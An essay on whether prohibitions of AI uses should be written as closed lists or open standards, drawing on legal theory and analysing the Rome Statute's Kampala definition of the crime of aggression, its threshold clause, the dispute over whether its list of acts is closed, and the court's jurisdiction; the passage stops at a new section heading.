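# Closed lists and open standards for prohibited uses of AI: the Rome Statute's definition of aggression as a model

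## The choice between a list of acts and a general standard

A legislature that wants to forbid conduct can list the forbidden acts, or it can state a general test and leave officials and courts to apply it. Legal theorists call these two designs rules and standards, and have argued for decades about when each works better. The question now matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to prohibit particular uses of it. The European Union bans a list of AI practices, while some American laws use broad tests such as harm or unreasonable risk.

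International criminal law offers a possible model for a list. In 2010, at a conference in Kampala, Uganda, the member states of the International Criminal Court adopted a definition of the crime of aggression as Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. The definition combines a general description with a list of acts such as invasion and blockade. Lawyers disagree on whether that list is closed. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy this design for AI, so the case for doing so has to rest on how it works.

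Kaminski (2023) points out in *The Developing Law of AI* that AI screening of job applicants could match people to employers efficiently or could worsen racial and gender discrimination. Consider, for example, a hypothetical employer whose software scores applicants by the sound of their voice and, for no good reason, gives lower scores to people with foreign accents. Existing discrimination law aside, the outcome would depend on how a statute on AI in hiring was written. If it prohibited only scoring faces, searching private messages and inferring pregnancy from purchases, the employer could quickly see that voice scoring was allowed, and rejected applicants would have no complaint until the legislature added it to the list. If the statute instead prohibited any use of AI in hiring that creates an unreasonable risk of unfair treatment, the applicants would have a case from the first day,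 but the employer would learn only from a tribunal whether the risk was unreasonable. Another employer, with a harmless tool that only transcribes interviews, may stop using it out of caution.

### The forms a prohibition can take

A closed list names every act that a provision prohibits. The American trademark statute, for instance, defines two kinds of "dilution" of a famous mark: blurring, which impairs the mark's distinctiveness, and tarnishment, which harms its reputation. A use that does neither is not dilution. An illustrative list gives examples of acts that fall under a general definition, which can also cover acts not on the list. For example, a federal rule of evidence lets American courts hear about a person's past misdeeds for purposes "such as" proving motive or opportunity, which leaves room for other purposes.

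A residual clause is a final item that extends a list to other acts of similar character and gravity. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, give the example of a ban, modelled on a Michigan statute, on leaving a "dog, cat, or another pet" unattended in a parked car. On their reading, a rabbit may well qualify, but an alligator does not, even if it is kept as a pet. A threshold clause narrows a list by adding a condition of seriousness that even a listed act must meet. Murder is on the Rome Statute's list of crimes against humanity, but a murder counts as one only if it forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. An open standard has no list, only a general test that somebody applies case by case, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

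Residual clauses seem a natural compromise between a closed list and a general standard, and Parchomovsky and Stein argue that lists with open endings often do better than either pure form. Courts reading such a clause ask whether the new case shares the trait that the named items have in common, not whether covering it would be good policy. This limits judges' discretion, but it can exclude conduct that is just as harmful. In a 1990 case in the District of Columbia, a man had beaten his wife's head against a toilet bowl. The weapons statute covered firearms and any "other dangerous or deadly weapon", with shotguns, knives and blackjacks among its examples. The court held that a fixed object was not a weapon of that kind, while accepting that it could injure a person just as badly.

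The trait that the listed acts share is not always obvious. American bankruptcy law does not cancel debts arising from fraud, embezzlement, larceny or "defalcation", a vague word for failing to account for money held in trust. The Supreme Court identified bad faith as the shared trait in the 1870s, but federal appeals courts still disagreed about how guilty a debtor's state of mind had to be until the Court returned to the question in 2013. Parchomovsky and Stein present the bankruptcy clause as a success, though debtors affected by that disagreement might not have agreed.

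### What words can settle in advance

Even a closed list leaves some uncertainty, because it uses general words. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart wrote that such words have an "open texture", meaning that they plainly apply in some cases, but in others nobody can be sure whether they apply. His example is a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. A motor-car is clearly a vehicle, but the word alone does not determine whether roller skates or an electric toy car count. Whoever must decide compares them with the plain case and makes a choice.

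Hart argued that better drafting cannot remove that choice, because legislators do not know every combination of facts that will arise. For the same reason, their aims are not fully settled. A legislature that bans cars from a park to keep it quiet has not yet weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car. If it fixes the meaning of "vehicle" and applies the word mechanically, it decides future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". In the hiring example, adding "scoring voices" to the list would still leave open whether the ban covers software that scores a transcript.

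Hart's American critic Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's words settle even the plain cases. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and somebody wants to put a working military truck there as a war memorial. Ordinary speakers would call the truck a vehicle, but as Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller objected that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If Fuller was right, applying any item on a list depends on the list's purpose, and a list differs less from a standard than it first appears. Such cases are rare, though, and most drivers know what the sign at a park gate means for them.

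Hart also gave a test for when a specific rule is workable. A rule against killing works because the killing almost always outweighs everything else about the situation, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. Too many circumstances affect what counts as careful driving for a specific rule to work, so the law requires "due care", and drivers may learn only afterwards what that meant. By this test, a list suits AI uses that would be wrong for almost anyone. It suits applicant screening poorly, because the effects of screening depend so much on the system and the setting.

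Hart describes another arrangement that AI legislators could borrow. The legislature enacts a vague duty, such as providing a "safe system" of work, and an agency then spells out what the duty means for each industry. Sanctions apply only after the agency has done so.

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the American legal theorist Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that binds even where it fits badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is over-inclusive because it prohibits harmless driving by some responsible fifteen-year-olds. It is also under-inclusive because it permits harmful driving by some dangerous adults. An official free to ignore the age limit and consider only whether each driver was responsible could correct both errors, but the limit would then be a rule of thumb, with no force of its own.

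A rule that covers too much is easier to correct than one that covers too little. A restaurant that admits a guide dog despite its "No dogs allowed" sign narrows the rule, and few people would object. Reading the same sign to exclude bears and pigs widens the rule, which, Schauer observes, seems to assert more authority. Judges have an old maxim to the same effect, that naming some things implies leaving out others. Schauer cautions that the asymmetry depends on the assumption that wrongly using official power is worse than wrongly failing to use it. Where courts accept that assumption, a prosecutor can decline to charge a harmless AI use that is on the list, but can't charge a harmful one that isn't until the legislature adds it.

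When drafters make a rule clearer, easier to use or better suited to its purpose, they usually make it worse in one of the other two respects. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver 1983) compares ways to keep unfit pilots from flying. A retirement age of sixty is clear and simple to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and passes some sick ones. A ban on any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident fits the purpose exactly but gives pilots almost no guidance. A detailed table of disqualifying medical conditions might also fit well, but it takes work to compile and to use.

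### When a list is worth its cost

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, explained the choice between precise and general laws largely as an effort to keep costs down. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two forms mainly by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule forbids before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard forbids afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, keeps this difference separate from how detailed the law is. A rule may be one line or a long annex, and a standard may have one factor or a dozen.

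On this argument, a rule costs more to write than a standard because somebody has to investigate the conduct and settle the answer first. The rule then saves money each time anyone uses it, because a lawyer can read the answer instead of predicting it and a court has less to decide. Since the extra cost of writing arises only once, a rule is cheaper overall where cases are frequent, while a standard tends to be cheaper where they are rare.

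Write R for the extra cost of drafting a list, s for what it saves per case, and n for the number of cases. The list pays when

n × s > R, or equivalently n > R/s.

If, to use invented figures, a list costs $2 million more to draft than a standard and saves $4,000 per case, it breaks even at 500 cases and is $10 million ahead at 3,000. But this assumes the cases are alike. If the 3,000 cases fall evenly into ten different kinds, and each kind needs its own $2 million study before its entry can be written, each entry saves only $1.2 million over its 300 cases, which is less than the study costs, so none of the entries is worth writing.

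So far the sum leaves out harmful uses that the list misses. Let a new use appear that the list does not name and that does h dollars of harm a month. The legislature takes T months to add it. A standard would have prevented some share p of that harm in the meantime, though rarely all of it, since enforcement takes time as well. The condition becomes

n × s > R + p × h × T.

In the example of the 3,000 similar cases, if the new use does $500,000 of harm a month and a standard would have prevented 80 percent of it, each month of delay costs $400,000. The list's $10 million advantage is then gone after 25 months. If the legislature acts after one year, the list is still $5.2 million ahead, but if it takes three years, the standard is $4.4 million ahead.

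The result is sensitive to p. If officials seldom enforce the standard and it would have stopped only 20 percent of the harm, the list remains the better choice for 100 months. If the standard, because it is vague, also deters firms from harmless uses worth $3 million, that loss counts in the list's favour and moves the original break-even point from 25 months to about 32.

Two of these quantities shift over time. Court decisions give a standard more definite content, as Hart noted of negligence law, so a list saves less in each case. The harm from uses the list misses may grow, because people look for gaps. Parchomovsky and Stein recall a figure described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, the "bad man" who cares only about what the law will do to him. Such a person can tell from a precise rule exactly how far he can go. A closed list of prohibited AI uses would give the same guidance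 to a company that wanted to sell something just outside it.

### Fair warning and the criminal law

The choice is also constrained by the principle of legality, under which nobody may be punished for an act that the law did not clearly forbid beforehand. Article 22 of the Rome Statute applies this principle to the International Criminal Court, and most national legal systems have some version of it.

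American courts require criminal statutes to be clear under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court said in 1926 that a criminal statute is invalid if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". The doctrine protects citizens who want to know what the law prohibits, and it prevents officials from prosecuting almost at will. Under a companion principle, the rule of lenity, judges should choose the narrower reading when a criminal statute can be read in more than one way.

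Montana lost a speed limit because its wording was too vague. The law made it an offence to drive faster than was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions, and by 1998 Montana was the only state with no numerical daytime limit for cars. In December 1998, on a driver's appeal against his convictions, the Montana Supreme Court (1998) held the clause void "on its face", so it could not be enforced even in clear cases. The court reversed the judgment in a companion case on the same ground. The justices split four to three, as Truck News reported in *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*, and the majority found that drivers had no fair notice of what speed was too fast.

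Courts can also fix a vague offence by narrowing it. Federal law made it a crime to deprive others of "honest services", and in 2010 the Supreme Court limited the offence to bribes and kickbacks. This in effect replaced a standard with a closed list of two items, and the list immediately proved under-inclusive. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of a mayor who had used his office to get his girlfriend city land at a discount, and of a state senator who had a profitable consultancy at a medical centre with an interest in his official work.

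Parchomovsky and Stein conclude from cases like these that American legislatures can hardly write criminal prohibitions as standards any more, and that a well-drafted list with a residual clause would be safe. Both claims go somewhat too far. Criminal law still punishes some failures to take reasonable care, which is a standard. And in June 2015, in *Johnson v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down a residual clause after several attempts to work out which crimes it covered. The statute named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives, then added any other crime that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Parchomovsky and Stein could fairly answer that this clause turned on a degree of risk instead of likeness to the named crimes. The case is still relevant to drafters of an AI offence, because "and any other use posing a serious risk" is a natural way to end a list.

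Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars punishment without law. In applying it, the European Court of Human Rights considers whether a person could have foreseen the risk of liability from the wording of the law, earlier court decisions and, if necessary, a lawyer's advice. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacies could sell complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The court ruled against him. It accepted general categories as a normal alternative to exhaustive lists, even if they leave grey areas, as long as the law is clear in the large majority of cases. It also expected people in business to take legal advice.

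These doctrines are strictest for criminal punishment because a conviction can take away a person's liberty and reputation, and clarifying the law later cannot restore time spent in prison. The US Supreme Court has said since 1982 that it tolerates more vagueness where the penalty is civil. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies only to criminal penalties, but the European Court of Human Rights considers a sanction's nature and severity as well as its label, so a heavy administrative fine can fall under it. Licensing rules can be the least precise, since an applicant refused a licence because a system poses an "unreasonable risk" learns this before acting and is not punished. That standard could be acceptable for refusing a licence but too vague for imposing a prison sentence. The Kampala definition had to meet the strictest of these requirements, which would not apply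 to an AI law enforced through licences or modest fines.

Actual laws can be compared by how clear the prohibition was beforehand, how officials have enforced it, what it missed or wrongly caught, and how long any repair took. Montana's speed law was unclear, and its enforcement record did not make up for that. One driver's three arrests, which The Christian Science Monitor described in *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all*, ended in the loss of the clause. It is hard to say whether the law had caught the wrong people, because drivers, police and judges had no agreed speed to measure against. Repair was quick, as the attorney general was seeking numerical limits by early January 1999 and the legislature adopted them that year. A later version of the statute, *Speed restrictions* in the Montana Code Annotated, sets limits of 70 miles an hour by day on ordinary highways and 25 in urban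 districts, and still requires drivers below those limits to go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent".

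## The Kampala definition of aggression

Governments took sixty-five years to define the crime of aggression, whereas Montana's legislature repaired its vague speeding offence within a year. In 1945 the Allied powers charged German leaders at Nuremberg with waging a "war of aggression", a term that the tribunal's charter left undefined. *Negotiating the Crime of Aggression* (de Hoon, 2020) recounts that the American and British negotiators had wanted a definition because, without one, the defendants could argue that they had acted in anticipatory self-defence. The French and Soviet negotiators refused. General Nikitchenko, a Soviet negotiator, pointed out that the states founding the United Nations had also failed to define aggression. The Americans and British had led the opposition to a definition in those earlier negotiations.

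Defence lawyers at Nuremberg argued that no law had made aggressive war a crime when their clients planned it, so punishing them would violate the principle of legality. The judges rejected this, citing a 1928 treaty, the Kellogg–Briand Pact, in which Germany and other states had renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Because "aggression" was undefined, tribunals soon ruled inconsistently. The main tribunal held that Germany's takeover of Austria in 1938 was not in itself an act of aggression, but a later Nuremberg tribunal held that it was, because whether an invasion was aggression could not reasonably depend on whether the invaded country resisted.

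The UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression by consensus in 1974, in Resolution 3314. The resolution begins with a broad definition drawn largely from the UN Charter and then lists specific acts, according to the United Nations' introduction to it, *Definition of Aggression*. The Assembly intended the definition to guide the Security Council, which responds to threats to peace, and not for trying individuals. McDougall (2026), in the lecture *The Crime of Aggression*, dismisses it as "a face-saving political compromise".

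At the Rome conference of 1998, some delegations wanted the new International Criminal Court to try only full "wars of aggression", while others preferred the wider category of "acts of aggression" defined in 1974. They also disagreed on whether the Security Council had to find that a state had committed aggression before the court could act. As a compromise, the Rome Statute included the crime without defining it. *The Crime of Aggression and Public International Law* (Wong 2016) explains that the court could not try the crime until states had agreed on a definition and on the conditions for exercising jurisdiction.

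A working group open to all states settled the definition in February 2009, and the Kampala conference adopted it unchanged in June 2010. The delegates spent their time in Kampala on jurisdiction. Ambos records in *The crime of aggression after Kampala* that they reached agreement shortly after midnight on the last day.

### Who can commit the crime

Article 8 bis has two paragraphs. The first defines the crime of an individual, and the second defines the act of a state in which that individual must have taken part. A prosecutor has to prove both the individual's crime and the state's act.

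To commit the crime of aggression, a person must be in a position "effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action. Ordinary soldiers therefore cannot commit it, as the American Branch of the International Law Association (2011) confirmed. A related amendment applies the same condition to accomplices, so a civil servant who drafts an invasion plan, knowing its purpose, does not commit the crime unless he also has this kind of control.

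A person need not hold formal office, so the clause could cover a business or religious leader who in practice directs a government's policy. Some of the Nuremberg judgments had used a wider test of whether a person could "shape or influence" policy. Ambos thinks that test would cover too many people in a democracy, but he also finds it highly questionable to exempt everyone below the top. The clause's narrow scope does make it easier to give fair warning, since a defence minister can get far more legal advice than the supermarket manager in *Cantoni*.

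The leader must have planned, prepared, initiated or executed the state's act. These verbs come almost unchanged from the Nuremberg charter. A leader who only planned an invasion can be guilty, but the invasion must have taken place.

The member states also adopted Elements of Crimes for the new offence, which list what the prosecutor must prove. The leader must have known the facts that made the use of force unlawful, but need not have judged it to be unlawful. A president who knew that the neighbouring country had attacked nobody cannot escape conviction by showing that he never thought about the UN Charter.

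### The threshold clause

Even when a state has committed an act of aggression, its leaders have committed a crime only if the act was, "by its character, gravity and scale", a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter. Under the Elements of Crimes, "manifest" is an objective test, so it does not depend on a leader's own opinion.

The clause is meant to keep small incidents such as border skirmishes out of the court and to protect leaders whose use of force was legally controversial. Ambos illustrates the second purpose with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Most international lawyers considered that invasion unlawful, but some respectable scholars defended it on the basis of an earlier Security Council resolution, so it might not have been a manifest violation. Iraq's own invasion of Kuwait in 1990 would easily have met the test.

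Ambos quotes the German scholar Andreas Paulus, who observed that a good lawyer can find reasons why almost any use of force is legal or illegal. If he is right, the clause's second purpose could favour governments with good lawyers. A court could limit this by asking whether independent experts find an argument credible, as Ambos in effect does for Iraq, but Article 8 bis contains no such instruction.

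Some states opposed the clause throughout the negotiations. According to the *Report of the Special Working Group on the Crime of Aggression* (2008) of the Assembly of States Parties (the body where the court's member states meet), they argued that every act of aggression is grave and manifestly violates the UN Charter, so a further test of seriousness made no sense. Supporters replied that the court should stay away from grey areas and that the definition needed the widest possible backing. The supporters prevailed. According to Ambos, many delegations agreed to reuse the 1974 list only because the clause set a high threshold.

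### The general definition and the seven acts

The second paragraph begins with a general definition. An act of aggression is a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN Charter. Force used in lawful self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation does not count. The paragraph then provides that any of seven acts shall "qualify as an act of aggression", whether or not anyone has declared war. In plain words, they are:

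- (a) invading or attacking another state's territory, occupying it as a result, even briefly, or annexing any part of it by force;
- (b) bombarding another state's territory, or using any weapons against it;
- (c) blockading another state's ports or coasts with armed forces;
- (d) attacking another state's army, navy or air force, or its fleets of ships or aircraft;
- (e) using troops stationed in a host country in breach of the terms on which it agreed to have them, or keeping them there after the agreement has ended;
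- (f) letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third;
- (g) sending armed bands, irregulars or mercenaries to carry out attacks as grave as the acts above, or being substantially involved in such attacks.

The items vary in breadth. "Any weapons" in (b) covers a very wide range of attacks, while (e) covers one kind of broken agreement. Under (e), a garrison that stays a week longer than agreed commits a listed act even if it never fires a shot. Ambos objects that (c) and (e) need not involve the use of force in the strict sense, and that (f) and (g) confuse committing aggression with helping another to commit it. Only (g) has its own gravity requirement, so the other six depend on the threshold clause to exclude trivial cases.

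These oddities come from the decision to copy the 1974 list word for word. In the working group's 2007 discussions, printed in the same volume as the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2007), some delegations thought the old list too imprecise for criminal law, while others warned that rewriting it would create numerous problems. Copying an already negotiated text was a sensible way to avoid another long negotiation, but it gave the court a list written for diplomats.

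*Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression* (2023), a handbook for governments circulated as an Assembly of States Parties document, states that a listed act must also satisfy the general definition. For example, a state that bombs an invader's airfields in self-defence commits an act that matches (b), but it does not commit aggression. The definition's wording is less clear on this than the handbook suggests, because it provides without qualification that the seven acts "shall" count as aggression. Still, the opposite reading would make every defensive war an act of aggression, which nobody seems to want.

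The general definition also sets the outer limit of the crime, whatever the status of the list. It covers only armed force, so it excludes economic embargoes, although some delegations wanted to include them. It also covers only force used by a state, so an armed group that attacks a country without any state's involvement does not commit aggression, however destructive the attack.

### The American objections and the Understandings

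The United States is not a member of the court and had stayed out of the working group. In Kampala its delegation argued that the definition had serious faults. Ambos summarises the objections of Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser. Koh argued that some uses of force would remain lawful and necessary, that the definition did not truly reflect customary international law (the unwritten law that arises from the practice of states), and that it might lead to unjustified prosecutions in national courts. He also said the working group had paid too little attention to how the definition depended on the rules for starting a case. Koh warned the conference against rushing to a conclusion without genuine consensus.

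The conference kept the definition but adopted "Understandings" about its meaning, several of which came from the American proposals. Understanding 4 limits the definition to the purposes of the Rome Statute, so it does not change the law elsewhere. Understanding 5 provides that the amendments do not give national courts any right or duty to try another state's aggression. Understanding 6 describes aggression as the most serious and dangerous form of illegal force, and requires judges to consider all the circumstances, including the gravity of the acts and their consequences. Understanding 7 deals with the three parts of the threshold.

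These replies met some objections better than others. Understanding 4 largely removes the worry about customary law, at least on paper. Understanding 5 is weaker than it looks because, as the Assembly of States Parties' handbook notes, a right to prosecute that the amendments do not create may still exist elsewhere in international law. In reply to the objection about consensus, the Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression's *Why ICC States Parties Should Ratify the Crime of Aggression Amendments* stresses that the negotiations were open to members and non-members alike. The institute campaigns for ratification, but the working group's reports also record that any state could take part on an equal footing.

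Understanding 7 was supposed to clarify the threshold, but its two sentences suggest different tests. The first requires that character, gravity and scale together "be sufficient" to show a manifest violation, which suggests that all three must be present. The second provides that no one of them can be enough alone, which suggests that two might be.

The Permanent Mission of Liechtenstein to the United Nations later brought together fifteen international lawyers and published their conclusions as *The Council of Advisers' Report on the Application of the Rome Statute* (2021). The lawyers generally agreed that two of the three criteria, character, gravity and scale, were enough for a manifest violation. "Character" meant whether the use of force was open to genuine legal controversy, "gravity" meant the damage to life, limb or property, and "scale" meant the size of the attack. Some of the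 lawyers thought that character must always be present, but that more gravity could make up for less scale, and more scale for less gravity.

Academic critics went further than the American delegation. Michael Glennon, an American law professor, called the threshold clause "irretrievably vague". He argued that excluding marginal cases does not make a law clear if nobody can tell from its words which cases are marginal. Ambos replied that the critics had proposed nothing more precise, and that a criminal offence based on the law on the use of force cannot be clearer than that law.

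The second reply is better, though it explains the vagueness without removing it. The first would not persuade a defendant, or a critic who would rather have no such crime. Ambos himself also wanted to require that the state had an aggressive purpose, such as long-term occupation or annexation. This would have made humanitarian interventions easier to exclude, but purpose is difficult to prove, and the working group dropped the idea for lack of support.

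### A border incursion

A small incursion shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose a defence minister sends thirty soldiers two kilometres into a neighbouring country to seize a smuggler. The neighbour has not attacked anyone or agreed to the operation. The soldiers exchange fire with border guards, wound one of them and go home after four hours.

The minister is in a position to direct military action and initiated the operation. The operation matches (a), an attack on another state's territory, and (d), an attack on its forces. It also satisfies the general definition, since it used armed force against a neighbour's territory with no claim of self-defence. Under any view of the list, the state has committed an act of aggression.

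The minister has probably not committed a crime, however. The operation's character counts against him because it had no serious legal justification, but its gravity and scale do not, since one person was wounded and thirty soldiers were involved for an afternoon. Under Understanding 7, character cannot be enough by itself, so the violation was not manifest. The neighbour could still complain that the minister's state used force illegally.

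Now suppose the minister sends 3,000 soldiers, who hold a town for a week and kill 200 people. All three components are present, and the case is easy again. If 300 soldiers held the town for two days and killed ten people, it would be hard to advise the minister with any confidence. The definition sets no threshold for troops or casualties, and the list doesn't help because all three operations match it equally well.

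Suppose instead that the 3,000 soldiers entered to stop a massacre of civilians. Some lawyers would defend the operation and others would call it illegal, so gravity and scale are present but character is in doubt. The minister could be guilty if two components are enough, but he is not if character must always be present. The drafters meant to keep such cases out of the court, which favours requiring character, although most of Liechtenstein's advisers preferred the general rule that two components are enough. A judge might avoid the choice by holding that a violation is not "manifest" while its illegality is seriously disputed.

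The threshold is therefore an open standard attached to a list, but it can only narrow the list. The vague residual clause in *Johnson*, by contrast, widened the statute. A minister who wants to be safe from prosecution can avoid the listed acts altogether, but this protects him only if the list is closed.

### Whether the list is closed

The strongest argument for a closed list comes from Article 22 of the Rome Statute, which requires courts to construe the definition of a crime strictly, not extend it by analogy, and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Ambos concludes that the list in Article 8 bis is exhaustive. The Statute's drafters wrote an open ending where they wanted one, as in the list of crimes against humanity, which ends with other inhumane acts of a similar character. Article 8 bis has no such ending. Some delegations took the same view in 2007. They suggested that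 states could amend the list if new forms of aggression appeared, and that the new item would apply only to later acts.

The opposite reading starts from the order of the two sentences. The first defines an act of aggression completely, using the word "means". The second makes the seven acts sufficient but contains no wording that limits aggression to them. It also refers to Resolution 3314, and under Article 4 of that resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Definition of aggression*, the listed acts "are not exhaustive". On this view, a court can convict a leader for an unlisted use of force without extending the law by analogy, because the general definition already covers it. McDougall calls the list illustrative, and the advisers convened by the Permanent Mission of Liechtenstein to the United Nations agreed that it is not exhaustive.

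The reference to Resolution 3314 helps this side less than it appears to. Article 4 allows the Security Council to decide that other acts are aggression. That power suits a political body responding to a crisis, but a criminal court cannot take over a power to add offences after the event. Several delegations feared that it would. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Special Working Group on the Crime of Aggression* (2009) records a comment at the group's last session that the reference did not import the whole resolution. If that is right, Article 4 is at most evidence of what the list originally meant.

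Under a third, intermediate position, the court may add only acts that resemble the listed ones. Ambos attributes a version of this view to Claus Kreß and Roger Clark, two scholars of the crime. States that supported the draft in 2008 described the list as open "at least to a certain extent". An unlisted act could count if it was similar in nature and gravity to the listed ones and also met the general definition. This position is attractive because a leader could not escape liability by slightly varying a blockade, while the seven acts would still limit what judges can do. Ambos objects that the text contains no residual clause allowing such additions, and that even an express clause would be hard to reconcile with a strict view of legality. He concedes, however, that international criminal law has never clearly defined the principle of legality and has largely ignored its requirement of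 precise wording.

The three readings differ only on acts not on the list. "Yes" in the table means that an act can count as aggression if it meets the general definition. For a conviction, the act would also have to meet the threshold.

| Reading | Listed act | Unlisted act like a listed one | Any other armed force by a state | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Yes | No | No | Ambos; some delegations |
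| Intermediate | Yes | Yes | No | Kreß and Clark; supporters of the 2008 draft |
| Illustrative | Yes | Yes | Yes | McDougall; Liechtenstein's advisers; some delegations |

The camps are not sharply divided. Kreß and Clark, for instance, were both among Liechtenstein's advisers, though that report does not claim that every adviser endorsed all of it. A person can also believe the list is not exhaustive and still want the court to be cautious about adding to it.

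The drafting history does not settle whether the list is closed. According to an early discussion paper of the Assembly of States Parties, an illustrative list would be hard to reconcile with the principle of legality, and an exhaustive one would interfere with Resolution 3314. A 2007 proposal would have ended the list with other uses of armed force "of a similar character and gravity", but most delegations found these words too vague, and some opposed them on grounds of legality. Another proposal would have covered similar acts that the Security Council had found to be aggression, but critics feared that this would weaken the court's independence. Supporters of a closed list can point out that the states considered both clauses and adopted neither.

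Their opponents can answer that the states did not close the list either. Some delegations had suggested closing it by deleting the reference to Resolution 3314, but the reference stayed. According to the Assembly of States Parties' record for 2007, the words "any of the following acts" were ambiguous, and some participants considered the ambiguity constructive. The ambiguity probably helped the states agree, but it would also help the defence at trial, because a lawyer could cite the drafters' own record to show that the text was ambiguous and then invoke Article 22.

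The illustrative reading fits the wording most naturally, but Article 22 is a serious obstacle to convicting anyone on that reading. The intermediate reading faces the same obstacle, because nothing in Article 8 bis limits the court to similar acts. Judges might prefer to interpret a listed item broadly. The phrase "any weapons" in (b) gives them ample scope to do so, and they would then not have to rule on whether the list is closed.

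The dispute makes little practical difference for conventional warfare, because invasion, bombardment, blockade and attacks on armed forces cover almost everything that armies do to each other. It matters most for methods that the diplomats of 1974 did not have in mind, such as cyber operations.

The Kampala wording could also lead to different laws in different countries. The Assembly of States Parties' handbook recommends that governments copy it into national law, but accepts that some may need to make the list of acts clearly exhaustive to satisfy their own rules on legality. A leader could then be safe from prosecution at home for an unlisted act but still face a charge at the International Criminal Court.

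### Jurisdiction and the lack of cases

No judge has yet had to choose among these readings. The court's jurisdiction over aggression took effect on 17 July 2018, after thirty states had ratified the amendments and the member states had separately decided to activate it. In August 2026 the Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression noted that the definition had still not come before a court.

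The rules on jurisdiction explain much of this. Article 15 bis governs cases that a member state refers to the court or that the prosecutor opens independently. It excludes a case if either the aggressor or the victim state is not a member of the court. A member state can also opt out in advance by filing a declaration. If none of these limits applies, the prosecutor must check whether the Security Council has found an act of aggression. If the Council has made no such finding within six months, the prosecutor needs permission from the court's pre-trial judges to continue, and the Council can still suspend the investigation.

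Lawyers also disagree about whose ratification is necessary. The reading most favourable to prosecution requires only that either the victim or the aggressor has ratified the amendments and that the aggressor has not opted out. The institute reports that most states and experts who have expressed a view accept this reading.

Under Article 15 ter, the Security Council can also refer a situation to the court, and the limits based on membership and consent then do not apply. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a referral, including one that concerns its own conduct.

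Both sets of limits applied to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Neither country was then a member of the court. ICLRS's *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* explains that Ukraine's membership from January 2025 did not help, because Russia had not been a member when it invaded. A Security Council referral was also unrealistic because Russia is a permanent member. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, says in its agreement with Ukraine on a special tribunal that the Rome Statute's jurisdictional rules prevent the court from acting in this case.

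That result came from the rules on jurisdiction. If the delegates in Kampala had discarded the list and prohibited any seriously unlawful use of force, the court still could not have tried Russian leaders for the invasion. If they had kept Article 8 bis exactly as it is but used the ordinary rules on jurisdiction, prosecutors could have charged aggression along with the court's other crimes. Siegle points out in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* that for those other crimes, jurisdiction over the place where the crime occurred is enough, whatever the suspect's nationality. A non-member can accept that jurisdiction by declaration, and Ukraine had done so for those crimes. An invasion followed by annexations also matches (a) on every reading of the list.

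The shortage of cases is therefore poor evidence against the drafting and no evidence for it. The uncertainty about unlisted acts and the threshold can fairly be attributed to the drafting, as can the exemption of subordinate officials and of armed groups acting without a state. These conclusions rest on the text and the negotiating record, and a trial might show that some of the problems are smaller than they look.

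Definition and jurisdiction were not wholly separate in the negotiations, however, because the working group treated its proposals as a package in which nothing was agreed until everything was. A wider definition might have led some states to demand even narrower jurisdiction or to reject the amendments. The members are now reconsidering jurisdiction. At a special session in 2029, they plan to consider a proposal to remove the exclusion of non-members and the right to opt out.

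The special tribunal for Ukraine will use a different version of the definition, which the Council of Europe's *About the Special Tribunal* describes as based on Article 8 bis. McDougall finds that the tribunal's statute repeats the leadership requirement, the threshold clause and the general definition, but leaves out the seven acts. It mentions Resolution 3314 only among the General Assembly resolutions that the judges must take into account when deciding whether a violation was manifest. International Law Blog's *The Crime of Aggression* (2025) points out that these also include the Assembly's resolutions on Ukraine. At the International Criminal Court, by contrast, an outside body's finding of aggression does not bind the judges. The tribunal's judges need only take the resolutions into account, but defence lawyers may well object to a test of seriousness that draws on political votes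 about the war in question.

Leaving out the list makes sense for a tribunal with only one conflict to consider. Its drafters already knew the facts, and item (a) was not needed to recognise an invasion. Without the list, the judges also do not have to decide whether it is closed, but they must still apply the threshold, and it is unclear how its three components combine.

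## Two acts the Rome Statute did not name: cyberattack and forced marriage

The Kampala list does not mention cyberattacks, so whether it covers a state that carries one out depends on how far judges can stretch words chosen in 1974 for armies, ships and aircraft. The Rome Statute's list of crimes against humanity similarly omits forced marriage, but it ends with a residual clause, and the International Criminal Court has convicted a man of forced marriage under that clause.

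### The advisers' reading of the aggression list

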